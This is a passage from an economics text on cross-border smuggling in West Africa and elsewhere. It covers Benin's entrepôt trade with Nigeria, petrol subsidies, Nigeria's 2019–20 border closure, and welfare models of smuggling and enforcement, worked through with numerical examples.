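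The evasion gap does not capture goods smuggled into Nigeria through Benin, because they go to Benin first. Golub (2012), in *Entrepôt Trade and Smuggling in West Africa*, found that the world's recorded exports of cars and rice to Nigeria were usually not much higher than Nigeria's recorded imports, so judging by the gap alone, there was hardly any smuggling. The goods arrive openly at the port of Cotonou, so researchers can check whether Benin imports more than its people could use, and whether the surplus consists of goods that Nigeria taxes heavily or bans.

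### How entrepôt trade works

An entrepôt is a trading hub that imports goods to send them on elsewhere. Benin adopted this kind of trade as its development policy in 1973, when the first oil shock enriched Nigeria. Large companies ship goods to Cotonou and sell them there, and the buyer declares them to customs only after the sale. Charges on consumer goods for domestic use total about 45%, including duty, value-added tax and fees. Charges on goods in transit to another country averaged only 4.5% in 2008.

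Most buyers declare that their goods are in transit to Niger, the landlocked country to the north, because goods bound there are charged the lowest rate. They then take the goods to Nigeria. In 2014 traders declared about 332,000 cars in transit, 326,000 of them for Niger, where people almost certainly buy fewer than 10,000 a year.

### Four products and two controls

Togo, Benin's western neighbour, is a useful comparison because it has a similar economy and only slightly fewer people but does not border Nigeria. The table gives Golub's figures for imports in 2008, in billions of CFA francs, and includes two goods that Nigeria restricted much less.

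| Product | Nigeria's barrier in 2007 | Benin's tax | Benin's imports | Togo's imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Ban on those over eight years old | 13.5% in transit | 424.4 | 80.6 |
| Cotton cloth | Ban | 0.4% in transit | 368.4 | 32.7 |
| Frozen chicken | Ban | About 45% for domestic use | 58.6 | 4.5 |
| Rice | 50% tariff | About 33% for domestic use | 132.1 | 12.8 |
| Frozen fish | Lower tariff | Up to 45% for domestic use | 5.3 | 7.0 |
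| Motorcycles | Lower tariff | Up to 45% for domestic use | 5.9 | 8.4 |

Benin's car imports were five times Togo's, and its imports of cloth, chicken and rice were ten to thirteen times Togo's. But Benin did not import more of everything, since it bought less fish and fewer motorcycles. Cigarettes and clothing do not fit the smuggling explanation, because the two countries imported about equal amounts even though Nigeria taxed cigarettes at 50% and banned clothing imports. Togo also supplies smugglers, so the comparison probably understates how much of Benin's trade was meant for Nigeria.

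Used cars were the most valuable part of the trade. Benin's car imports peaked at about $80 per person in 2012–14, against a West African average of about $10. Cloth imports exceeded $100 per person in 2008–14, when the regional average was about $7.

Frozen chicken is odd because importers declare nearly all of it for domestic use and pay the full tax. Golub could not explain why they do not declare it in transit. If they can pay the 45% tax in Benin and still profit, chicken must sell in Nigeria for at least 45% more than its untaxed price in Cotonou.

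Almost all of Benin's imported rice is parboiled, which Nigerians prefer and the Beninese do not. This is the best evidence that rice is smuggled into Nigeria. Nigeria doubled its rice tariff from 50% to 100% between 2007 and 2013 and then banned rice imports by land, while Benin's rice imports rose sharply from about 2012. Benin's own taxes affected only how traders declared the rice. When Benin cut the tax on rice for domestic use from 33% to 14% in 2014, the share declared for transit or re-export fell from about half to about a quarter.

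### What made the trade rise and fall

Nigeria's barriers explain which goods went through Benin, but not why the trade was so unstable. Golub and Mbaye found that Benin's imports of nine products that Nigeria protects reached about $4 billion a year in 2011–14, or half of Benin's national income. About 80% of these imports probably went to Nigeria. The imports then fell by around half in 2015–17.

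Nigeria had tightened its rules, for example by banning car imports by land in 2016, but its economy was also in recession after oil prices collapsed. The naira's fall on the parallel market also made smuggled goods more expensive. Golub and Mbaye think the recession mattered far more than the rules. They argue that if enforcement had cut off the supply from Benin, Nigeria would have imported more through its own ports, but those imports fell too. Rice, which people need even when they are poor, recovered in 2016–17 despite the land ban. The argument is weaker for cars, which had not recovered by 2017, because the ban, the recession and Benin's higher transit tax on cars all affected them within a few years.

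Taxes along the route also affect the trade. In 2003 Benin raised its effective tax on cars in transit from 3.2% to 10.9%. The number of cars in transit through Benin fell by about 40,000 that year, while the number through Togo rose by about 12,000. Some traders evidently changed ports, but most of the lost trade did not reappear in Togo. The tax was not the only cause, because a political dispute also closed the Nigerian border for a week that August.

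### Measured price gaps in Senegal and The Gambia

The studies of Benin infer price gaps from taxes and bans. Golub and Mbaye (2009), in *National Trade Policies and Smuggling in Africa*, measured such gaps directly for The Gambia, a small low-tariff country that Senegal almost surrounds. In October 2006 they asked wholesalers in the two capitals for their prices. Sugar cost 90% more in Senegal, flour 33% more and rice 13% more.

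They then compared The Gambia's net imports with what Gambians probably ate, assuming that they ate as much per person as the Senegalese. In 2004 the country imported four times as much sugar as it needed. The surplus was smaller for wheat, and there was little sign of one for rice. Gambian wholesalers confirmed that they had largely stopped selling rice for the Senegalese market. Three products are too few to locate the break-even gap, but the surpluses follow the order the model predicts, and a gap of 13% was apparently too small to make smuggling worthwhile.

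### Why concealment is cheap

The border between Benin and Nigeria is about 800 kilometres long and has far more unofficial crossings than official posts. Traders use constantly changing tracks and a network of canals. When customs officers patrol one canal, the traders dig another. Warehouses and pairs of markets line both sides, so smugglers do not have to build a supply chain from scratch.

Colonial governments drew this border through existing communities. Yoruba speakers live on both sides in the south and Hausa speakers in the north, and both groups have traded across the region since before colonial rule. Smugglers cannot sue a partner who steals a shipment, but these ties lower their costs by letting them lend to people whose families and reputations they know. An outsider would need a much larger price gap to break even.

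Bribing customs officers lowers the cost of smuggling further. In a 2017 press interview quoted by Golub and Mbaye, a Nigerian rice trader described paying officers 1,000 naira a bag to give him a time, a date and an unwatched route. Even if a bag cost only 9,000 naira, a price reported at one border market in 2019, the bribe would be about 11% of its value, and it reduces the chance of being caught to almost zero. By comparison, a legal importer owed a 70% tariff in 2018.

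### Benin's stake in the trade

Benin's government had good reason not to stop this trade. Import taxes supply about half of its tax revenue. In 2012–15, goods in transit and for re-export provided 41% of those import taxes, and cars alone provided 25%. Including goods that importers declared for domestic use but sold to Nigeria, the share was about half. Roughly a quarter of Benin's tax revenue, or 3–4% of national income, therefore depended on Nigeria's trade barriers. By 2017, transit and re-exports provided only 11% of import taxes.

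Benin collected no tax on smuggled petrol, which offset part of this gain. Golub and Mbaye put the loss at about 1% of national income, and one of their two sources is a government estimate of $37.5 million a year. But their other figures imply a national income of around $8 billion, so $37.5 million would be less than 0.5%. By either estimate, Benin's treasury gained much more than it lost.

The trade also provided jobs and profits. Golub and Mbaye estimate that it generated about 20% of Benin's national income, with entrepôt trade contributing 18 percentage points and petrol 2. For entrepôt trade, they assume that goods meant for Nigeria were worth half of national income and that an average of 36% of this value stayed in Benin as wages, profits and taxes. That average depends heavily on cars, for which they assume 70%. Golub's earlier study used 40% for cars, which would reduce the contribution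 of entrepôt trade from 18% to 15% of national income.

### Petrol and the end of the subsidy

Petrol went the other way, from Nigeria to Benin. Nigeria subsidised it for decades, while Benin kept its official price near the world price. Between 1991 and 2016 a litre cost on average $0.22 more in Benin. Smugglers carried petrol across in canoes, on scooters and in cars with enlarged tanks. Their share of Benin's petrol market rose from about 10% in 1999 to 83% in 2001, and was still around 80% in 2013.

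President Tinubu ended the subsidy at the end of May 2023, which removed most of the price gap almost immediately. Voice of America (VOA) reported that the price of smuggled petrol in Benin doubled within weeks, from 350 to 700 CFA francs a litre. Roadside sellers lost their customers to service stations, which charged about 650. VOA reported that the black-market trade in Togo and Cameroon also collapsed. Decades of policing had not reduced smuggling as much. Between 1984 and 1986, Nigeria closed every service station within 10 kilometres of Benin, with little effect.

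Nigeria's recorded petrol use fell from 66.9 million litres a day to 48.4 million in June 2023, according to Africanews' *Nigeria fuel demand falls following end of subsidies* (2023). Smuggling doesn't account for the whole fall of 18.5 million litres, because the price in Nigeria had nearly tripled and people drove less. A subsidy on each litre also rewards sellers for overstating their deliveries, so some of the petrol recorded earlier may never have existed. Recorded use stayed low, averaging 49.8 million litres a day from September 2024 to April 2025, according to the head of the petroleum regulator in TheCable's *NMDPRA*.

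Smuggling did not disappear. Legit.ng's *Why Nigeria Fuel is Sold at Cheaper Rates in 2 Neighbouring Countries* reports that smuggled petrol was again cheaper than official petrol in Benin and Niger, and points to the weak naira. If the naira loses a third of its value against the CFA franc and Nigerian stations do not raise their prices, their petrol becomes a third cheaper for a buyer from Benin. A price gap can therefore reopen without a formal subsidy. In October 2026, Nigerian customs auctioned 22,175 litres of petrol seized near the border (Oritse, 2026, *Customs auctions 22,175 litres of seized petrol*). That is less than a large tanker lorry holds, and it shows only that some people still find the trade worthwhile.

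### The border closure of 2019–20

Nigeria tried to curb the inward trade by raising the cost of crossing the border, while leaving its import barriers in place. It partly closed its land borders in August 2019, stopped all goods from crossing them in October and kept the policy until December 2020 (Bello 2022, *Did border closure cause food inflation in Nigeria?*). The main target was rice.

After the border closed, the price of a 50-kilogram bag of rice in the Nigerian border town of Badagry rose from 9,000 to 22,000 naira, more than the monthly minimum wage, the director of the town's market told Modern Ghana. Motorcyclists had been bringing in about 3,000 sacks a day before the closure. The price rise fits the model, since the closure increased both the concealment cost and the chance of capture. Anyone who could still get through earned more on each bag and could afford a larger bribe.

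One market cannot show what happened nationally. Nelson (2020), in a master's thesis, compared food prices in the four months before and after the closure and found that prices rose for both foods that compete with imports and foods that do not. Nelson takes this as evidence of smuggling, but general inflation could have raised both, and only a difference between the two increases would point to the closure.

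Supporters of the closure had evidence, but much of it was weak. BusinessDay cites growth in Nigeria's rice output from 4.66 to 4.78 million tonnes, but that was for 2018–19, mostly before the closure began. It also cites a 57% fall in official rice imports from Thailand, but those imports had been only 2,796 tonnes in the first half of 2019, and official figures miss smuggled rice. Impakter's report that Nigeria collected record import taxes is better evidence, because revenue would rise if some traders moved from the land border to Nigerian ports.

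Smugglers adapted to Nigeria's border closure by using more unofficial paths, splitting their loads, passing goods through several intermediaries and travelling at different times. Transport operators negotiated payments with officials at checkpoints. Onyekachi Nnabuihe, a security researcher, reports these findings from fieldwork between 2020 and 2022 in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Border Closure Failed to Stop Smuggling. Here's Why* (2026), and concludes that the closure reorganised the smuggling networks instead of destroying them.

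The interviews are convincing about routes and bribes, but they cannot measure the volume of smuggling. The price of rice at Badagry more than doubled, which probably would not have happened if as much rice had crossed as before. The closure most likely reduced smuggling for a time, at a high cost to consumers and to legal traders, who could not use back roads without breaking the law.

### Rice since the closure

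Nigeria later lifted its ban on importing rice and other staple foods, but by August 2026 the government was planning to review that decision. Trade unions asked it to let imports continue until farmers could safely return to their land, allAfrica reported. Oboh (2026) reports in *Nigeria’s rice revolution collapses as 90 mills shutdown* that more than 90 of the country's 260 integrated rice mills have shut.

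Rice smuggling also continues. Mbele (2026), in *Smugglers block Ota-Idiroko Road as illicit trade thrives*, reports that smugglers had been blocking a main road at will for months while bringing in rice, turkey and groundnut oil from Benin. Customs said it was unaware of this. In September the customs commander for the same area told Usim (2026), in *We battle smugglers daily to protect legitimate trade*, that smugglers had attacked officers on about two occasions. The service has since sought support from traditional rulers, and is building a jetty and renovating a school. Because smugglers depend heavily on local communities, this outreach may raise their costs more than another patrol would.

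Nigeria and Benin also plan to link their customs computers. Officers from both countries already share a building at Sèmè-Kraké, the main crossing, but cannot see each other's declarations in real time, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria, Benin Integrate Customs Systems to Cut Border Delays* (2026). The link should speed up legal trade, but most smugglers avoid official posts. To detect goods falsely declared as bound for Niger, Benin would need to check whether they ever arrived there.

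### Relief from bad policy, or a drain on Nigeria

Economists disagree about whether stopping this trade would benefit a country in Nigeria's position. Deardorff and Stolper, in *Effects of Smuggling under African Conditions*, argue that people in many African countries smuggled mainly to survive, because governments had banned useful imports, rationed foreign currency and made legal trade almost impossible. Smuggling brought in what people needed, often at no greater real cost than legal trade, and forced protected local monopolies to compete. Whether smuggling raises welfare overall depends on conditions that a formal model has to specify.

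Used cars in Nigeria fit this view well. Nigerian factories assembled about 100,000 cars a year at the end of the 1970s but fewer than 5,000 by 2012, so the ban on older cars mostly deprived buyers of cheap transport. The ban also protected little tax revenue, because a government collects no tariff on goods it keeps out.

The opposing view is that smuggling helps to destroy the industries a government is trying to build. In 1980 The Gambia imported 25% more textiles than Senegal, although its economy and population were only about 15% as large. Golub and Mbaye say the resulting smuggling contributed to the collapse of much of Senegal's textile industry. The disappearance of an industry is therefore poor evidence that protecting it was always pointless. It is unclear, however, whether smuggling closed Nigeria's rice mills, since the government had also allowed legal imports.

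Petrol smuggling cost Nigeria money whatever the merits of its industrial policy, because the treasury's subsidy on each litre that went to Benin benefited foreign drivers and their suppliers. Golub also counts lost tariffs on goods such as rice as a substantial cost to Nigeria, but still thinks the country would gain from lower import barriers. He suspects that reform is difficult partly because influential Nigerians profit from the smuggling.

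## Judging whether smuggling does harm

When traders smuggle rice into Nigeria from Benin, the treasury loses tax revenue, but Nigerian families pay less for rice. To judge whether smuggling harms a country as a whole, economists add up its effects on buyers, producers, smugglers and the treasury. A tariff usually makes a small country poorer, because it raises prices and keeps out goods that people would have bought. It therefore once seemed obvious that evading the tariff would undo some of the damage.

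In *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling*, Bhagwati and Hansen (1973) showed that smuggling can leave a country worse off even when it makes goods cheaper. When an importer pays a tariff, the money goes to the government, which can spend it or give it back. A smuggler instead uses up resources on longer routes and hidden compartments, and this waste may exceed the benefit of cheaper goods.

Whether smuggling harms a country depends on what happens to legal trade. If smuggling drives out legal trade completely, the country may gain or lose. If smuggled and legal goods sell side by side at the full tariff-inclusive price, the country must lose. If the tariff was already so high that nobody imported legally, the country must gain. Even so, the older view has persisted. Ferrier (2008), in *Illicit Agricultural Trade*, lists Bhagwati and Hansen among those who found smuggling around protective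 tariffs to be helpful or neutral.

### One tariff, several outcomes

Suppose a good costs 100 on the world market, the tariff is 50, and nobody makes the good at home. At the legal price of 150, people buy 1,000 units and the treasury collects 50,000. Each time the price falls by 1, they buy another 10 units.

Smugglers now bring in 400 of the 1,000 units and spend 50 on hiding and moving each one. The price stays at 150 because importers still bring the other 600 units through customs and pay the tariff, so consumers gain nothing. The treasury loses 20,000, and the country is poorer by that amount because the smugglers spend all of it on hiding and moving the goods. If the cost of hiding and moving a unit instead rose steadily from zero for the first smuggled unit to 50 for the last, the smugglers would spend 10,000 and keep 10,000 as profit, and the country would lose 10,000.

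The result is different if anyone can smuggle any quantity at a cost of 30 a unit. Competition pushes the price down to 130, and legal importers, who cannot sell below 150, stop importing. Consumers save 20 on each of the 1,000 units they bought before. They also buy 200 more, worth on average 10 more to them than the price. They gain 22,000 in total, but the treasury loses all 50,000 of its revenue. If smuggling costs only 5 a unit, the price falls to 105 and consumers gain 55,125, which is more than the treasury loses.

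| Case | Price | Consumers gain | Smugglers' profit | Treasury loses | Effect on the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 units smuggled at a cost of 50, beside legal trade | 150 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | −20,000 |
| All trade smuggled at a cost of 30 | 130 | 22,000 | 0 | 50,000 | −28,000 |
| All trade smuggled at a cost of 5 | 105 | 55,125 | 0 | 50,000 | +5,125 |
| All trade smuggled at no cost, but smugglers charge 130 | 130 | 22,000 | 36,000 | 50,000 | +8,000 |
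| Tariff of 150 had stopped all trade; smuggling costs 30 | 130 | 72,000 | 0 | 0 | +72,000 |

When smuggling replaces all legal trade and earns no profit, the effect on the country is

½m(t − s)² − sM

where t is the tariff, s the cost of smuggling a unit, M the quantity that people would import legally without smuggling, and m the extra quantity they buy for each unit fall in price. The first term is the benefit of the additional imports, which economists call *trade creation*. The second is the cost of moving existing imports to a more expensive route, or *trade diversion*. In Golub's handbook chapter *Informal cross-border trade and smuggling in Africa*, most of the theory of smuggling comes down to comparing these two amounts.

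In the example, the two terms are equal when smuggling costs about 8.6 a unit. Smugglers can undercut legal importers at any cost below 50, so between 8.6 and 50 smuggling is worthwhile for them but harms the country. They do not pay for the treasury's loss, so they have no reason to consider it.

A ban, or a tariff high enough to stop all legal trade, makes M zero, which removes the second term. With a tariff of 150, for example, the legal price would be 250 and nobody would buy. Smuggling then costs the treasury nothing, and the country benefits from any smuggled unit that people value at more than the full cost of bringing it in.

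Bhagwati and Hansen also considered a government that uses the tariff to reach a target level of home production. This makes smuggling look worse. If home producers need a price of 150 to reach the target, the government has to offset any fall in price caused by smuggling with a higher tariff or stricter border enforcement. Consumers then gain nothing from smuggling, and whatever smugglers spend is wasted.

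### Costs, profits and bribes

The second and fourth rows of the table have the same price, consumer gain and revenue loss. Their effects on the country differ by 36,000 because smugglers spend 30 a unit on the crossing in one case and keep it in the other. Someone who observes only prices and customs receipts cannot tell the two cases apart.

A bribe counts like a profit in this calculation, since the officer gains what the smuggler loses. A border where smugglers pay bribes may therefore waste less than one where they have to dig canals. But this holds only if a smuggler's profit counts for as much as a family's savings or a school's budget, and if the smugglers live in the country. Everyone other than the smugglers loses 28,000 in both cases. High profits also attract people who spend money trying to get a share of them, which turns part of the profit into waste.

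Established smugglers can benefit from a strict border. Deardorff and Stolper repeat a story told by Sir Maurice Dorman, a former governor of The Gambia. Smugglers asked him for stricter enforcement because smuggling had become so easy that newcomers had competed away all the profit.

The calculation also assumes that a unit of tax revenue is worth as much as a unit of consumer savings. When smuggling costs 30, consumers gain 22,000 and the treasury loses 50,000, so smuggling would be harmless only if revenue were worth 44% of its face value or less. That might be true of a government that wastes most of what it collects. If a government has few other taxes and pays for clinics from its tariffs, revenue could be worth more than its face value, and smuggling would do more harm.

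### How camouflage lowers the price

Bhagwati and Hansen's theory does not easily explain markets where legal and smuggled goods both sell for less than the tariff-inclusive price. Legal traders lose money on every unit, so they should leave. The economist Mark Pitt noticed something similar in Indonesia, where traders legally exported rubber at a loss. His explanation, published in 1981, was *camouflage*. A firm that bought a lot of rubber but legally exported none would attract attention, so it exported some legally to hide the rubber it smuggled.

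Suppose every importer in the earlier example has to bring in one legal unit for each smuggled one, and smuggling has no other cost. A legal unit costs 150 and a smuggled one 100, so competition pushes the price to the average, 125. The importer loses 25 on each legal unit and earns 25 on each smuggled one. People now buy 1,250 units, and importers pay the tariff on half of them. Consumers gain 28,125 and the treasury loses 18,750, so the country gains 9,375. Cutting the tariff from 50 to 25 would have had the same effect.

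Pitt called the difference between the tariff-inclusive price and the actual price, here 25, the *price disparity*. It is separate from the price gap across the border, which is also 25 in this example but would have been 50 without smuggling.

Camouflage does not guarantee a gain. If importers also spend 10 on hiding each smuggled unit, the price is 130 and the country gains 2,000, but it loses if hiding costs more than about 13 a unit. This limit is higher than the 8.6 for smuggling that completely replaces legal trade, because the treasury still collects the tariff on half of the goods.

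Whether camouflage occurs depends on how customs officers choose whom to inspect. *Smuggling, trade, and price disparity* (Martin and Panagariya, 1984) made the probability of detection part of the firm's decision. As Jensen and colleagues summarise the result, the price must fall below the tariff-inclusive level if legal trade makes a firm less likely to be caught. If the risk depends only on how much the firm smuggles, legal trade offers no protection, and smuggled and legal goods can sell together at the full tariff-inclusive price, as in the first row of the table.

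Richard Cooper's price data from Indonesia suggest that the gap between market prices and tariff-inclusive prices can be large. Fausti (1991), in *Smuggling and Parallel Markets for Exports*, reports that goods with tariffs of up to 100% sold wholesale for an average of 82% of their tariff-inclusive price. For tariffs between 100% and 200%, only 39% of the tariff above 100% was reflected in the price. Above 258%, a higher tariff was associated with a lower price. Consumers of heavily taxed goods were paying much less than the full tariff-inclusive price. The data do not show whether Indonesia gained, since that depends on how much smugglers spent and how much revenue the treasury still collected.

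### When stricter enforcement makes a country poorer

In Pitt's model and in Martin and Panagariya's, competition eliminates importers who pay the tariff on all their goods. Jensen and colleagues wanted to explain markets where some firms smuggle and others do not. They assumed that some firms can hide goods more cheaply than others, perhaps because their managers are more experienced or have relatives in customs. They also assumed that only a few firms compete, which keeps the price above cost and allows honest firms to survive.

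Suppose four firms import the good from the earlier example, and each chooses its quantity while taking the others' quantities as given. Two are honest and pay 150 a unit. The other two smuggle half of their goods and spend 10 to hide each smuggled unit, so their average cost is 130. The price settles at 162, compared with 170 if all four were honest. The smuggling leaves the country about 2,100 better off, counting everyone's gains and losses.

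The government now tightens inspections, at no cost to itself. Hiding a smuggled unit costs 20 instead of 10, and the two smuggling firms cut the smuggled share of their goods from 50% to 40%. The effects look like a success:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled units | 320 | 218 |
| Tariff revenue | 28,000 | 31,520 |
| Price | 162 | 165.2 |
| Total spending on hiding goods | 3,200 | 4,352 |

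After the crackdown, smuggling is down by about a third and revenue is up by 13%. But consumers pay more, the smuggling firms lose profit, and smugglers waste more on hiding fewer goods. Overall, the country is about 3,200 worse off.

Jensen and colleagues prove that stricter enforcement lowers welfare whenever the smuggled share falls by a smaller percentage than enforcement rises. If enforcement rises by 10% and the share falls by 5%, firms spend about 4.5% more on hiding for each unit they import, so no saving offsets the higher price. When hiding costs are payments to the government, there is no waste to reduce, and stricter enforcement always does harm.

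The result depends on the starting point. If hiding the goods had cost 40 a unit in the example, ending smuggling altogether would have made the country about 7,800 better off. The model also assumes that enforcement only serves to stop the smuggling of harmless goods.

Competition has different effects in the two theories. In Bhagwati and Hansen's theory, the country is better off with fewer smugglers when smuggled goods sell at the full price, because the smugglers' spending benefits nobody else. In the camouflage theory, more firms push the price down, so the country gains from additional smugglers or honest importers if hiding uses no real resources. If hiding is expensive, more smuggling firms can make the country poorer, but more honest importers can still help. The price is also a weaker test for smuggling than earlier models implied. In the example, the price is 162, well above the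 legal cost of 150, although half of the firms smuggle. Jensen and colleagues interpret high cigarette prices in American states in the same way.

Fausti goes further and concludes that smuggling must either raise welfare or end. In his model of exports, firms compare the certain profit from legal trade with the risky profit from smuggling, and only those willing to bear the risk smuggle. His conclusion does not hold for the imports described above. When smuggling costs 30 a unit and replaces all legal trade, smugglers cover their costs indefinitely while the country loses 28,000.

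### Smuggling around bad policies

Deardorff and Stolper kept Bhagwati and Hansen's method but changed its assumptions to match what they had seen in Africa. The most important change was to count the real resources that legal importers lost to delays over permits, foreign currency and customs. Bhagwati and Hansen had assumed that a legal importer pays only the world price and the tariff.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 added to the price in the earlier example consists of such delays and only 20 is tariff. The treasury then collects 20,000. Smuggling at a cost of 30 still lowers the price to 130 and gives consumers 22,000, but it now makes the country 2,000 richer instead of 28,000 poorer, because smuggling the goods wastes no more than importing them legally.

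This is plausible where permits are scarce, but Deardorff and Stolper admit that their evidence is more anecdotal than systematic. One of their own anecdotes is evidence against it, because it involves a large real cost. They report that smuggling coffee from Uganda or Tanzania into Kenya was so profitable that a trader could ruin a truck, probably a new Mercedes, on a single trip and still make money.

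Quotas also change the result. Golub cites Jean-Paul Azam's finding that smuggling past a binding quota creates trade and therefore improves welfare. For example, under a quota of 1,000 units, licensed importers might buy at 100, sell at 150 and keep the difference. If smugglers bring the price down to 130, the licensed importers still make money, so they continue to import their 1,000 units and smugglers add 200. Consumers gain 22,000, licence holders lose 20,000, and the country gains 2,000. The price gap and the smuggling cost are the same as with the tariff, but no legal imports shift to the more expensive smuggling route.

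The gain is larger if one domestic producer dominates the market. A quota lets that firm raise its price without attracting more imports, and smuggling takes that power away.

Deardorff and Stolper's third example is a marketing board, a state body that buys an export crop such as cocoa at a low official price and sells it abroad. Farmers who smuggle part of their crop earn a higher average price, so they grow more. The board may then buy more cocoa and earn more profit than if it had stopped all smuggling. But if farmers do not grow more, smuggling only moves money from the board to the smugglers.

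Restrictions on machinery and spare parts can do more damage than restrictions on consumer goods, because they reduce what the country can produce. Governments often let favoured industries import parts at the world price, while other industries paid much more or went without. Smugglers supplied these other industries. Deardorff and Stolper worry that a government that sees output falling will blame something else and tighten its controls, which lowers output further. They suggest that smuggling can slow this spiral by limiting the initial damage.

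Deardorff and Stolper call African smuggling "an unequivocal blessing" and compare it to a fever, which helps a sick person but is no substitute for health. "Unequivocal" is too strong, since their own examples depend on production that responds to prices and on legal trade that wastes as much as smuggling does. They disagree with Bhagwati and Hansen mainly about M, the amount of legal trade that smuggling displaces. They think most of the smuggled goods would never have moved legally, so governments lost little to smuggling. This is easier to believe of Guinea or Uganda, where they say controls had nearly eliminated the official economy, than of a country with a working customs service and a moderate tariff.

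Golub accepts that smuggling brings jobs and cheap goods but doubts that it helps a country develop. Most governments lose revenue that could have paid for public services, and honest traders face unfair competition. People may also come to admire tax evasion. He cites an estimate that informal cross-border trade provides income for 43% of Africans, but the figure includes herders and farmers who sell cattle and grain across unguarded borders, as they have for centuries. Cattle cost 20–25% more in Nairobi than in Ethiopia and Somalia, mainly because of differences in climate, income and grazing land. The trade in cattle and grain feeds people without evading much tax, so its benefits are weak evidence about the effects of smuggling cars or sugar.

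Both sides agree that removing bad policies would be better than relying on smugglers to get around them. While such policies remain, the possibility of smuggling affects which policy is best. A government can make imports more expensive and exports more profitable by devaluing its currency, or by taxing all imports and subsidising all exports at the same rate. O'Connell (1992), in *Uniform Commercial Policy, Illegal Trade, And The Real Exchange Rate*, found that the uniform tax and subsidy leave the country worse off because they give people a reason to trade illegally.

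### Avocados in Costa Rica

Costa Rica provides a test of the theory when imports are banned. On 5 May 2015 it stopped imports of Hass avocados from Mexico and eight other countries, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica evaluates lifting ban on Mexican avocados*. The stated purpose was to protect local trees from sunblotch, an avocado disease. Wholesale prices in the first quarter of 2016 were 47% higher than a year earlier. Importers complained that some traders were shipping Mexican avocados to Panama and driving them into Costa Rica (The Tico Times' *Costa Rican importers decry black market avocados 1 year after ban*, 2016).

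Before the ban, Costa Rica imported about 15,000 tonnes of avocados a year, mostly from Mexico, according to *¿Quién paga el aguacate?*. Metivier and Bouet estimate that smugglers brought in 4,668 to 10,232 tonnes a year, replacing roughly a third to two-thirds of that trade. Even the lower figure means that the ban leaked heavily.

Metivier and Bouet found that Costa Rica was necessarily better off with avocado smuggling than it would have been under a ban that nobody broke, which agrees with Bhagwati and Hansen's result for a tariff that stops all trade. In most of Metivier and Bouet's estimates, however, Costa Rica was worse off than before the ban, because smuggled avocados cost more to bring in than legal ones.

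In a few cases the country did even better than under free trade. This happened when weak enforcement made smuggling cheap and the country also gained from better *terms of trade*, meaning that its imports became cheaper relative to its exports. A large buyer can sometimes lower the price of its imports by buying less. A country that bought 15,000 tonnes of avocados a year is unlikely to have lowered the price much, so these cases are probably the least realistic.

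Smuggling can "necessarily" improve welfare only if the avocados do not bring in sunblotch. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Ruiz Hidalgo notes that Costa Rica had imported avocados since 1995 without any infection, and that a University of Costa Rica laboratory found no sunblotch in the samples it tested in 2014. Shields (2022), in *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*, reports that a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2022 that the government's risk assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis. But a weak risk assessment does not prove that there was no risk. Mexico had argued that sunblotch was already present in Costa Rica, and the panel found that its evidence did not establish this, according to Kobayashi, in *Costa Rica — Measures Concerning the Importation of Fresh Avocados from Mexico*. If the disease was absent, smuggled avocados could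 have harmed local growers by introducing it.

### Barriers that protect health or safety

Additional imports are the main benefit of smuggling when a barrier protects an industry, but they are the source of the harm when it keeps out a disease or a dangerous product. In the second case, the calculation should also include the expected damage from each smuggled unit, much of which falls on people who neither bought nor sold it.

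Even a small risk can turn a gain from smuggling into a loss. In the last row of the first table, smuggling past a prohibitive tariff was worth 72,000 to the country. Suppose the barrier is instead a ban on a plant that can carry a disease, and an outbreak would cost 10 million. The gain disappears if smuggling raises the yearly chance of an outbreak by 0.72 percentage points.

In a case Ferrier describes, American customs officers in August 2005 intercepted express mail from Japan to California containing 450 citrus cuttings, which later tested positive for citrus canker, a plant disease. The disease was expected to cost Florida about $169 million a year, and its establishment in California would probably have cost between $173 million and $890 million. If the package had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of establishing the disease there, the expected damage was between about $380 and $2,000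 per cutting, which is more than almost any buyer would gain from a cheaper lemon tree.

Smuggled goods are also likely to be more dangerous than legal imports, because nobody inspects or treats them. Traders sometimes pass off wild animals as captive-bred, and wild animals are more likely to carry disease. Smuggling can therefore do harm even if it only replaces legal trade one for one and no tax is lost. The models of Pitt and of Jensen and colleagues do not include the damage done by a firm that camouflages untreated fruit among inspected fruit.

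The size of the damage is usually very uncertain. Ferrier cites two estimates of what invasive species cost the United States each year, $4.9 billion and $137 billion. Ferrier models how much people will smuggle after a ban and leaves the resulting harm to later research. The model predicts more smuggling when buyers and sellers respond little to price, or when the country has few other suppliers. A sudden ban on the main source of a staple food is therefore likely to lead to heavy smuggling. In Vietnam, which had banned Chinese poultry, traffickers brought more than 1,000 chickens a day into one border province, where a pound of chicken could sell for a dollar or more, compared with 30 cents in China.

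A ban can also increase the damage from the smuggling it fails to stop. Ferrier cites work by Christopher Costello and Carol McAusland showing that when a barrier makes a crop more profitable at home, farmers plant more of it, so a pest that gets through has more to destroy. Narrower rules reduce this problem. The United States once admitted Mexican avocados only to northern states, where winters were too cold for the pests to survive. This kept more trade legal, although Ferrier finds that dividing a country into zones can encourage smuggling under some patterns of production and consumption.

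Many trade barriers protect both health and an industry, so we can't tell from their official purpose whether evading them does harm. Strict border controls are easier to justify when an independent assessment finds a serious risk and goods that pass inspection can still enter legally. Even then, the social costs of enforcing a ban have to be weighed against the damage it prevents.

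## Setting detection and penalties

A government that wants less smuggling can catch more smugglers or punish them more heavily. Catching them takes officers, scanners and courts, while raising a fine takes little more than a change in the law. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, asked which combination leaves society best off. That combination nearly always allows some offences, because catching the last few offenders would cost more than the harm they do.

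Becker adds up three costs. If N is the number of offences, p the probability of catching and convicting an offender, and F the punishment expressed in money, then

total loss = D(N) + C(p, N) + bpFN

D is the harm from the offences minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of police and courts, which rises with both p and N. The last term is the loss to society from the punishments. For a fine, b is about zero, because the treasury receives what the offender pays. For prison, b is greater than 1, because the prisoner loses income and freedom and taxpayers pay for the guards. The government chooses p and F, which together influence N.

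This approach assumes that each additional offence does more harm than good. Where smuggling makes a country better off, as it did when Costa Ricans evaded the avocado ban, the government has little reason to spend anything on detection.

### Why a high fine looks cheapest

In the earlier break-even example, officers catch one crossing in ten, the fine is 50 and the smuggler breaks even at a selling price of 122.2. Each capture therefore costs the smuggler 172.2 in lost goods and the fine, an average of 17.2 per crossing. Any combination of p and F with the same average loss gives the same break-even price.

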